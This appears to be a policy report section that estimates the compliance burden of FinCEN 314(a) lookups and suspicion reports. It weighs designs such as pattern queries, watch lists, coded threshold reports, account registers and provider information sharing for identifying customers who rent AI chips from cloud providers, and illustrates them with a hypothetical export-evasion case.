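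If every search in fiscal 2025 took 32 minutes, the total would be about 51 million hours, or the full-time work of about 24,500 people. That averages nearly two people at every institution on the list, which is hard to believe because the list includes credit unions with a staff of ten. But four minutes may be too high for a large bank, because software searches a whole list in one pass. Searching 265 names, the average for a two-week period in 2025, takes hardly more staff time than searching 20.

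If each institution spent half an hour loading each of the 26 lists, half an hour on each true match, and a quarter of an hour on each of ten namesakes for every true match, the total would be about 370,000 hours a year, one-seventeenth of the figure from FinCEN's method. If a quarter of the institutions instead worked by hand at four minutes a name, the total would be about 1.9 million hours. These inputs are guesses. To get better ones, FinCEN would have to measure how long a search with no match takes. It asked firms for that information in 2025.

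The official average fits small institutions worst. The Independent Community Bankers of America objected in *FinCEN underestimates information collection burden* (2025) that a single request sometimes takes its members several hours, and it asked FinCEN to make separate estimates for institutions of different sizes. A credit union told FinCEN that its staff may need one to two days to review a request, and another commenter said that the software is costly and does not remove the need for manual checks. But one commenter called the process manageable for a small community bank, and another described the cost and effort at their institution as minimal.

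FinCEN replied that its four minutes were per subject, while the complaints were about whole requests, which in its figures contain about five subjects each. But a request that size would take 20 minutes, not a day or two. The comments make more sense if the credit union meant the whole fortnightly list by "a request". One or two eight-hour days spent on 265 subjects is between 1.8 and 3.6 minutes each, less than FinCEN's four-minute average. So the two sides may roughly agree on the time per name, and the complaint may be that a small credit union spends up to two working days a fortnight on a search that almost always finds nothing.

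Most of the organisations that commented wanted fewer false matches. America's Credit Unions, a trade association, says in *Calling on FinCEN to improve Section 314(a) information requests* that the biggest difficulty is the "frequent absence of core identifiers", such as a date of birth or a tax number. It asked for more detail about subjects, advance notice of unusually large requests, and an alert when FinCEN replaces a faulty file, since a firm that misses the correction has searched for the wrong people.

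FinCEN's average probably leaves out most of the time clerks spend ruling out namesakes. The bureau estimates how many searches are difficult from the share that end in a confirmed match, but a clerk may spend just as long on a namesake who turns out to be someone else. The size of the omission depends on how many namesakes clerks check for each true match, a figure nobody has published. With one true match in about 1,500 searches, ten namesakes per true match at an hour each would add only 24 seconds to the average search. A hundred would add four minutes, doubling the average.

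The cost falls almost entirely on firms. FinCEN spends about $1.1 million a year on its own staff to run the programme. By its estimates for federal requests in 2024, firms spent nearly $11,000 for each of the 58,700 matches they confirmed. On the lower estimate of 370,000 hours, they spent about $700 per match. The agency requesting a search pays none of the firms' costs, so adding a doubtful name to a request costs the requester almost nothing.

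### What the routine reports cost

Filing is only part of the work of bulk reporting, but it is the easiest part to estimate. FinCEN puts the average time to complete a suspicion report at about two hours (America's Credit Unions, 2024). Firms filed 4.8 million of them in fiscal 2025, which would take 9.6 million hours and cost about $1.15 billion at the same hourly rate. The 21.5 million cash reports are shorter, and firms can automate much of the form. At an assumed ten minutes each, they would take another 3.6 million hours and cost about $430 million.

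Together that is around 13.2 million hours. FinCEN's method for 314(a) gives almost half as many, even though it involves only 6,883 subjects, compared with more than 26 million reports. This is because every firm has to search for every subject, while only the firm that handles the cash files a cash report. If the lower estimate of the search time is right, the lookups take about 3% as many hours as the reports.

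A letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts the cost of complying with the anti-money-laundering rules at $59 billion a year across the sector, which is far larger than any of these sums. The letter attributes "tens of millions of low-value filings" to outdated thresholds. On the figures above, filling in both kinds of report accounts for less than 3% of the $59 billion, and 314(a) for little more than 1%. Most of the rest presumably goes on checking customers, monitoring their transactions and looking into alerts that never become reports. Some of that work is done to produce suspicion reports, so higher thresholds might save more than filing time alone. But a bank that only answered lookups would still have to identify its customers.

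A central database also costs money to run, and the audit trail for stock markets went far over its original budget. Banks don't pay for FinCEN's database the way brokers pay for the audit trail, but cloud providers might be asked to pay for a database of their customers' data.

### A large and a small cloud provider

No government has published an estimate for a cloud lookup. The table uses the invented provider with two million accounts and a small one with 5,000, and supposes that a clearing office sends a list of six names every fortnight. Loading a list takes half an hour, and checking an apparent match takes ten minutes. If the large provider searches by name alone, it gets 243 apparent matches per list, three of them real. Loading the list and checking the matches takes 41 hours. The small provider would get fewer than one apparent match per list on average.

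For the reports, the table assumes that 500 of the large provider's customers and two of the small one's are above a threshold in any month. It assumes five minutes for each monthly update and two hours for each new customer, with 200 new customers a year at the large provider and one at the small one. It also assumes that the large provider files 200 suspicion reports a year and the small one files one. Each report takes two hours, as at a bank, plus 20 minutes for each of ten alerts that don't result in a report. America's Credit Unions also gives FinCEN's average of 100 minutes for checking who owns a company that opens a bank account, which the last two rows use.

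| Task | Large provider, hours a year | Small provider, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Named lookups, all accounts, names only | 1,066 | 16 |
| Named lookups, large chip renters only | 17 | 13 |
| Monthly threshold reports | 900 | 4 |
| Suspicion reports | 1,070 | 5 |
| Ownership check on every company, once | 833,000 | 2,100 |
| Ownership check on large chip renters, once | 3,300 | 8 |

Ownership checks take far more time than searching or reporting. Checking every company that has an account would take 400 people a year at the large provider and one person a year at the small one. Limiting the checks to customers who have rented 64 or more AI chips at once cuts this work by more than 99%. A government that wants to limit the burden on providers should therefore focus mainly on which customers they have to verify, because the choice between lookups and reports changes the total much less.

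The small provider's figures would be very different if it specialised in GPUs. If it had 300 customers, all renting chips by the hundred, it would have to check every one. The ownership checks alone would take 500 hours, and monthly updates perhaps another 300 hours a year. The provider might have fifteen employees, and a restricted company may prefer this kind of provider.

Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. FinCEN estimates that each firm spends five hours a year naming a contact person and documenting how it uses requests, plus ten cents per search for technology and data security. A cloud provider would have to write or buy search software, and no vendor has a product for cloud records yet. Fifty providers could share one tool, but each would need to adapt it because their accounts and billing systems differ so much.

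### Trading speed against work

Shorter deadlines are hardest to meet when the request is vague. The large provider needs 40.5 hours to check the apparent matches for a list of six names without other identifiers, so meeting an eight-hour deadline would take six people with no other work. An eight-hour deadline is reasonable for a request for a single email address or cryptocurrency wallet, which takes minutes, but not for a list of names. Under the EU's rule, an incomplete order does not start the deadline, so an authority in a hurry has to supply good details.

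Emergency deadlines also require someone to be available at night. Judge-Raza advises providers to set up round-the-clock procedures for emergency orders. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees. Large providers already have security teams working in shifts that could take this on. A small provider would put an engineer on call, who would have to judge in the middle of the night whether an order from a foreign prosecutor was genuine. Criminals have impersonated police to obtain customer data, and short deadlines make this easier.

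How often the clearing office sends lists affects both the workload and the wait. One commenter asked FinCEN to send them no more than once a month. On the half-hour assumption, monthly lists would save each firm about seven hours a year, but names would wait about eight days longer on average to go out. Daily lists would cut the average wait to half a day, but a firm that loads each list by hand would spend 180 hours a year doing so instead of 13. If software fetched and ran the lists without help, their frequency would hardly affect the workload, and staff would deal only with the apparent matches.

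Another commenter suggested that FinCEN send requests directly to the software companies that run searches for many banks. Thousands of employees would then not have to upload the same file. Banks are already allowed to give these companies the lists if the companies keep them confidential, so few new people would see the names. But FinCEN would probably need to vet the companies itself instead of leaving that to the banks.

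A standing search is the fastest arrangement. The provider's system keeps the names and checks every new account against them, so an agency would learn about Blue Mesa's new account on the day it opened. The extra work is moderate. If the large provider opens 400,000 accounts a year and keeps each list active for twelve months, the new accounts produce about 1,250 false matches a year, which take about 210 hours to check. With a 90-day limit, checking takes about 50 hours a year.

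The work involved is therefore a weak objection to standing searches. A stronger objection is that every provider would hold a current list of suspects, which the bank rules normally avoid. A 90-day limit would cut the number of names on file at any time by three-quarters. An agency that wanted to continue a search after 90 days would have to make a new request and give its reasons.

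## Designs that combine lookups with limited reporting

A standing search makes a lookup last longer, but the agency still needs a customer's name. Other designs would let it describe the behaviour it is looking for instead, see how much compute unnamed customers rent, search providers' records directly, or rely on providers to report suspicious activity.

| Design | What the agency sends | What providers send | When providers send it |
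|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern query | A description of behaviour, to every provider that rents out AI chips | A count of the customers who fit, then their identities | After an incident or a tip |
| Standing watch list | Names and identifiers with an end date, to every provider | An alert to the clearing office | When a listed subject signs up |
| Threshold report without names | A request for one customer's identity, if a report raises concern | Chips, dates and the parent's country, under a code | When a customer passes the threshold, then monthly |
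| Register that providers keep | A query that runs on every provider's file | The matching account details | Automatically, on each query |
| Suspicion reports with sharing | Nothing | A report to the clearing office and a warning to other providers | When a provider becomes suspicious |

### Pattern queries

In November 2016 the US government asked a federal court to let the IRS serve a John Doe summons on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, demanding records about customers the IRS could not name. To get approval for such a summons, the IRS must show a judge that it covers a definite class of people, that there is a reasonable basis for believing they may have broken the tax laws, and that the information isn't readily available elsewhere.

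The class was every US person who had made a virtual currency transaction from 2013 to 2015. The IRS had no evidence against any particular customer, but it had noticed that far fewer people appeared to report bitcoin on their tax returns than Coinbase had customers. According to the court's order, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase* (2017), Coinbase claimed 5.9 million customers, while only 800 to 900 people a year had filed electronic returns listing property that was probably bitcoin.

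The court let the IRS serve the summons on Coinbase, which refused to comply. In July 2017 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let an anonymous customer join the case. According to Fortune's *Judge Blasts IRS Over Bitcoin Probe, Lets Coinbase Customer Fight Summons* (2017), she warned that the IRS's reasoning would entitle it to the records of every bank customer in the country, since people are known to under-report tax.

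After learning from Coinbase that most customers traded very little, the IRS narrowed its request to accounts that had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 in a single year. It also dropped people who had only bought and held bitcoin, and those whose payments Coinbase had already reported on a standard tax form. That left 14,355 account holders, about one in 400 of the customers Coinbase said it had.

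Corley enforced this version in part in November 2017. Coinbase had to hand over names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers and transaction records, but not passport copies, customer-verification files or correspondence. The IRS had asked for everything at once to avoid coming back to court. Corley answered that many of these people might owe nothing, and that the IRS could issue a summons about a named taxpayer if it needed more. She also rejected the argument that each account had to show signs of wrongdoing, because an IRS summons doesn't require them. Steptoe's *Coinbase John Doe Summons* (2018) puts the final number of customers at about 13,000.

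A pattern query to cloud providers could address both of Corley's concerns. An agency looking for the unknown maker of a harmful model would first ask each provider only how many customers fit the description. If fifty providers report 400 matches in total, the agency can narrow the description until perhaps 30 remain, and only then ask who they are. The IRS took eight months to narrow its demand because it had written it without knowing how small most accounts were.

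Pattern queries, in which the government asks a provider to search its billing records for customers who fit a description, fill the largest gap in a plain lookup. A provider needs only a few hours to write the search. The customers who fit the description lose some privacy, and nearly all of them are harmless because dangerous customers are so rare.

The legal footing is less certain. Corley distinguished the Coinbase summons from the one in *Humble Oil*, an older case in which the IRS used a summons for general research on taxpayers it had no particular reason to suspect. A query asking who rents 5,000 GPUs looks like research, while one about a particular model and offence looks like an investigation. Congress wrote the John Doe procedure for taxes, so another agency would have to rely on its ordinary subpoena power or get a new statute. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie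 v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain phone users' location history from a company, but it sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the "geofence" warrant, which covered phones near a robbery, was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). A cloud query would be legally safer if it asked only for billing totals and not for login addresses, which can show where somebody was.

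### Standing watch lists

American companies already check customers against lists the government publishes, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies. A watch list for investigations would work the same way, except that the names would be secret and each would have an end date. A listed company could then no longer escape notice by switching providers.

Checking every customer at sign-up produces many false matches on shared names, about 1,250 a year at the hypothetical provider with two million accounts. Providers could instead check a customer when it first rents 64 or more AI chips. Only about one account in a thousand ever does, so the provider would get roughly one false match a year. The alert would still come early enough in export cases, because a company has to rent the chips before it can train anything, but a hacker using one small server would never trigger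 it.

Every provider would hold a current list of suspects, which is a privacy problem. A suspect could also test the list by applying to several providers and seeing which ones turned him away. Private set intersection would solve both problems for exact identifiers. Each night the provider would compare that day's roughly 1,100 new accounts with the agency's encoded list, without learning of any match. But neither the plain list nor the encoded one would identify a suspect who forms a new company.

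### Threshold reports without names

A provider could report a large customer under a code instead of a name. The report would give the type and number of chips, the data centre, the dates, the country of the ultimate parent, and whether the provider had confirmed the parent. The clearing office would ask who the customer was only if the report met a condition written in advance, such as a total above the export rule's 12 million TPP and a parent in a restricted country.

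The code that replaces a customer's name has to be the same at every provider, or the office can't add up that customer's rentals. Providers could calculate it from the company's registration number and a secret number that they share and the government doesn't have. If the code used only the registration number, an official could recover every name by calculating the codes for all the companies in a public register. With fifty providers holding the secret number, one of them might leak it, so it would be safer for an independent body to calculate the codes.

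These designs let the agency see large customers that nobody has named, which a lookup can't do. The agency still has to ask providers who a customer is, as regulators now do with stock trades in the audit trail. Each identity request leaves a record outside the agency, and the provider can challenge the request.

The code protects mid-sized customers much better than the largest ones, because very few companies rent 48,000 chips at one site and an official who reads the news could guess which one it was. The Stored Communications Act may also be an obstacle. It protects records "pertaining to" a customer, and a report of a customer's chip-hours is arguably such a record even without a name. This design would take about as much work as ordinary threshold reports, 900 hours a year at the large invented provider, plus a few minutes for each identity request.

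### Registers that an authority searches directly

German banks must keep a separate file of basic facts about every account. According to BaFin's *Account information access system*, the file includes the account number, its opening and closing dates, and the names and birth dates of the holder and anyone authorised to use it. BaFin, the financial regulator, searches the files for its own work and for criminal investigators. The Federal Central Tax Office searches them for tax offices, welfare agencies and bailiffs.

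In a letter that the transparency site FragDenStaat published, BaFin describes how a search runs. It forwards the request electronically to the banks in the system, whose computers look for matching accounts and send back the details. BaFin then checks the results against data-protection rules and passes them to the agency that asked. PASS Consulting's *PASS Account Retrieval Service for banks*, which advertises software for these searches, states that neither the bank nor the customer notices a search. The agency learns which accounts exist but not what is in them, and it needs a separate legal basis to demand statements.

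The number of searches through the tax office has grown enormously.

| Year | Searches through the tax office |
|---|---|
| 2005 | under 9,000 |
| 2011 | almost 63,000 |
| 2015 | 302,000 |
| 2017 | 692,166 |
| 2019 | 915,257 |
| 2021 | 1,140,580 |

The first two figures come from Haufe's *Behörden fragen zunehmend Kontodaten von Bürgern ab* (2012), the one for 2019 from Basic Tutorials' *Monitoring*, and the rest from papers of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The government has told the Bundestag that the early figures can't be compared with recent ones because the law and the technology have changed. Much of the growth comes from new users. Bailiffs gained access in 2013, and since 2016 they have been able to use it for debts of less than 500 euros.

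FinCEN's 314(a) requests covered 6,883 subjects in fiscal 2025. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, ran about 165 times that many searches in 2021. The purposes are very different, since most German searches concern taxes, benefits and unpaid debts, but so is the effort required. A 314(a) request needs a certification, takes up to a month and creates work for thousands of firms, while a German search only requires the agency to submit a form.

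In June 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld searches for criminal investigators and tax offices, but found the provision for welfare agencies unconstitutional because it didn't say clearly which agencies could search or for what purposes. Parliament had until May 2008 to fix it. According to a Bundestag (2021) paper, mass searches and searches on a hunch are also unlawful, and an agency must justify each search with concrete circumstances or general experience. An agency that searches over a million times a year is unlikely to face much scrutiny of any single search. Peter Schaar, then the federal data-protection commissioner, told a newspaper in 2012 that what the court had meant as an exception had almost become routine.

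Nobody knows how well the German searches work. The government said it had no information on what they had achieved, because the tax office passes on the results and hears nothing more. A later commissioner called for an evaluation.

A register would clearly speed up lookups at cloud providers. Its common format would force providers to record each customer's legal name and registration number, so a search could find the customer behind an account called "dht-prod". Agencies would also no longer have to reveal suspects' names to fifty companies. But provider staff could no longer notice an agency looking up journalists, and each provider would have to build a permanent access point to its customer records, which hackers would try to use. The scheme would also need a new exception to the Stored Communications Act, because an automatic answer discloses customer information just as a written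 one does.

### Suspicion reports and sharing between providers

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks voluntarily share customer information with each other. Once a bank registers with FinCEN, the law protects it from liability when it shares information with another registered institution to identify possible money laundering or terrorism.

FinCEN's guidance of 12 June 2026 makes it easier for banks to share information under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. Willkie's *FinCEN issues guidance urging financial institutions to combat fraud through information sharing* (2026) explains that banks may share information in real time, by phone, in writing or through an electronic platform. They may share information about suspected fraud without first identifying the proceeds, but they still may not share suspicious activity reports or reveal that one exists. The examples in the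 U.S. Treasury press release include IP addresses, logins from distant places and several accounts with similar identity details, all of which cloud providers see every day. K2 Integrity's *Himamauli Das on FinCEN's 314(b) Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance lacks the force of law but leaves banks with "fewer reasons not to participate".

A cloud version would let a provider start a warning, which no lookup does. Suppose one provider finds that Desert Heron pays through an unrelated company. The provider files a suspicion report with the clearing office and sends the payer's account number to the other providers. One of them finds the same payer behind Blue Mesa, perhaps within hours and without an agency request. Sharing the account number with other providers is legally easier than filing the report, because the Stored Communications Act restricts giving customer records to governments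 but generally allows a provider to give them to another company if they don't include the contents of messages or files.

A system in which cloud operators warn each other about suspicious customers would find few cases that no operator already suspected. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of three operators, pays its bills and gives plausible answers offers none of them a reason to warn the others. Sharing full customer lists would expose the company, but it would also create a bulk register held by private operators, many of them competitors.

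A wrong warning could also cause a small company to lose its servers at every provider at once, with no agency to appeal to. The large hypothetical provider spends 1,070 hours a year filing suspicion reports, and reading two warnings a day from other providers, at ten minutes each, would add about 120 hours.

Under section 7.306 of Commerce's 2024 proposal, a provider could have won an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme for deterring abuse, alone or in a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) argued that Commerce should make such programmes the normal route and identity checks the fallback. The Institute expected hackers to sign up through American front men or under fake American identities, and thought that checks would merely inconvenience a capable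 foreign state. It also asked for minimum standards, time to set up a programme, and a chance to fix faults before losing the exemption.

The exemption would weaken named lookups because an exempt provider would have no verified names to search. A rule could limit the exemption to ordinary customers and keep identity checks for large chip renters, who find it harder to use a false identity.

### A worked case

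This example combines coded threshold reports, identity requests and ordinary lookups. Providers check who owns any customer that rents more than 1 million TPP of AI chips, about 28 Nvidia B200s, and send a coded report on the day the customer gets the chips. If a foreign customer has more than 12 million TPP and its ultimate parent is unconfirmed or in a restricted country, the clearing office subpoenas the customer's identity, and the provider has ten days to answer. There is no watch list and no direct access to providers' files.

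In a hypothetical case, a Singapore company called Copper Lantern starts a 60-day training run on 1 March 2027, using 4,000 B200s rented from an American cloud company at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The chips total 144 million TPP, twelve times the export rule's trigger, and the full run would take about 2 × 10^25 operations. Copper Lantern has told the operator that its parent is a holding company in Luxembourg, but not that a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns that parent.

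The coded report arrives on day 1 with the ultimate parent marked as unconfirmed. The clearing office reviews it and sends a subpoena on day 4, and the operator answers on day 14. BIS now has a name, the Luxembourg parent and the number of the Hong Kong bank account that pays the bills. On day 16 it searches for that account number at the other 49 operators, using private set intersection, and on day 26 it finds a match at an operator in Jakarta. The account also pays the bills of Silver Reed, another Singapore company, which rents 300 B200s, or 10.8 million TPP, just below the trigger. BIS has meanwhile asked the authorities in Luxembourg who owns the holding company, and they answer on day 28.

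| Party | Day 1 | Day 14 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor operator | Copper Lantern's name, payer, chips and Luxembourg parent | Also that the government has asked who the customer is | That the owner is in Shenzhen and the rental needs a licence |
| Clearing office | That a coded customer has 144 million TPP and no confirmed owner | The customer's name | The name, the owner and the link to Silver Reed |
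| BIS | Nothing | The name, the payer and the Luxembourg parent | The owner in Shenzhen and both rentals |
| Jakarta operator | That Silver Reed rents 300 chips | The same | That an agency is interested in Silver Reed's payer |
| Other 48 operators | Nothing | Nothing | That an agency has searched for one account, but not whose |
| Copper Lantern | Its own plans | Nothing about the inquiry, unless the operator talks | That BIS has found it |

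With plain lookups, BIS would have had no name to send on any of these days. A monthly threshold report would have arrived on 1 April, day 32.

The design only partly succeeds. By day 30 the run is half done, and Copper Lantern may already have copied the partly trained model, which would let it continue elsewhere. With 48,000 chips, it would have finished a run five times as large on day 26, before Luxembourg answered. The clearing office already had the coded report on Silver Reed, but under a different code because Silver Reed and Copper Lantern are separate companies, and only the bank account connected them.

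The case also depends on Copper Lantern leaving its ultimate owner blank. If it had supplied forged papers naming a Luxembourg resident, and the operator had believed them, the report would have shown a confirmed parent in an unrestricted country and nobody would have asked about it. An honest customer would also go unquestioned, which is the purpose of leaving names out of the reports. A German drug company renting the same 4,000 chips would appear in the clearing office's files as a code, a country and a number, and only the operator would have its name.

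The number of honest companies that would get an identity request depends on how many have owners a provider can't confirm in time. That number could be large, because investment funds and family trusts own many technology companies.

### Why limited reports tend to grow

The best argument against combining the two is that the reports won't stay limited. A government that can only look up named customers needs a new law and a new system before it can collect customer data in bulk. Once providers are filing coded reports, it can lower the threshold from 1 million TPP to 100,000, or add a field for the customer's name, by changing one line in a rule. Even if the rule stayed the same, faster chips would push more small firms over the threshold.

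Governments also extend these systems to new purposes. German account searches began as a measure against money laundering and terrorism, according to onvista's *Behördlicher Blick aufs Konto*, and bailiffs now use them to find debtors' savings. When searches in the first half of 2017 were up 83% on the same period of 2016, Andrea Voßhoff, then the data-protection commissioner, said that the state keeps extending such powers to more agencies once it has them, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Behörden fragen deutlich häufiger Kontodaten ab*. Germany also receives bulk reports. Under an international agreement, foreign banks have sent it their German customers' year-end balances since 2017, and reports on cryptocurrency will follow in 2027, according to *Finanzamt kennt seit Oktober den Kontostand*. FinCEN described its June 2026 guidance as a clarification, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands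 Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) calls it a significant broadening.

More reports don't necessarily lead to more results. Germany's financial intelligence unit received a record number of suspicion reports in 2025 but passed on significantly fewer analyses, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The German searches fit this argument poorly, however, because they are lookups. The banks kept the data throughout, yet searches still rose more than a hundredfold. The 314(a) requests also nearly doubled in two years once agencies could file them electronically. The effort of making a request seems to keep numbers down, whichever side holds the records.

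Governments also sometimes scale back reporting. The SEC removed investors' names from its audit trail. According to a headline in Compliance Alliance's *June 2026 Newsletters* (2026), the GAO flagged gaps after the Treasury narrowed the reporting of company owners. The NSA's power to request phone records ended because Congress had given it an expiry date and did not renew it.

Congress could use the same device for cloud reports. It could also define the threshold by rank, so that it always covered the thousand largest renters even as chips got faster, and name the agencies and purposes in the statute, as the German court required. A later Congress could undo any of these limits, most easily after an attack. The USA PATRIOT Act, which contains both section 314(a) and section 314(b), became law 45 days after 11 September 2001.
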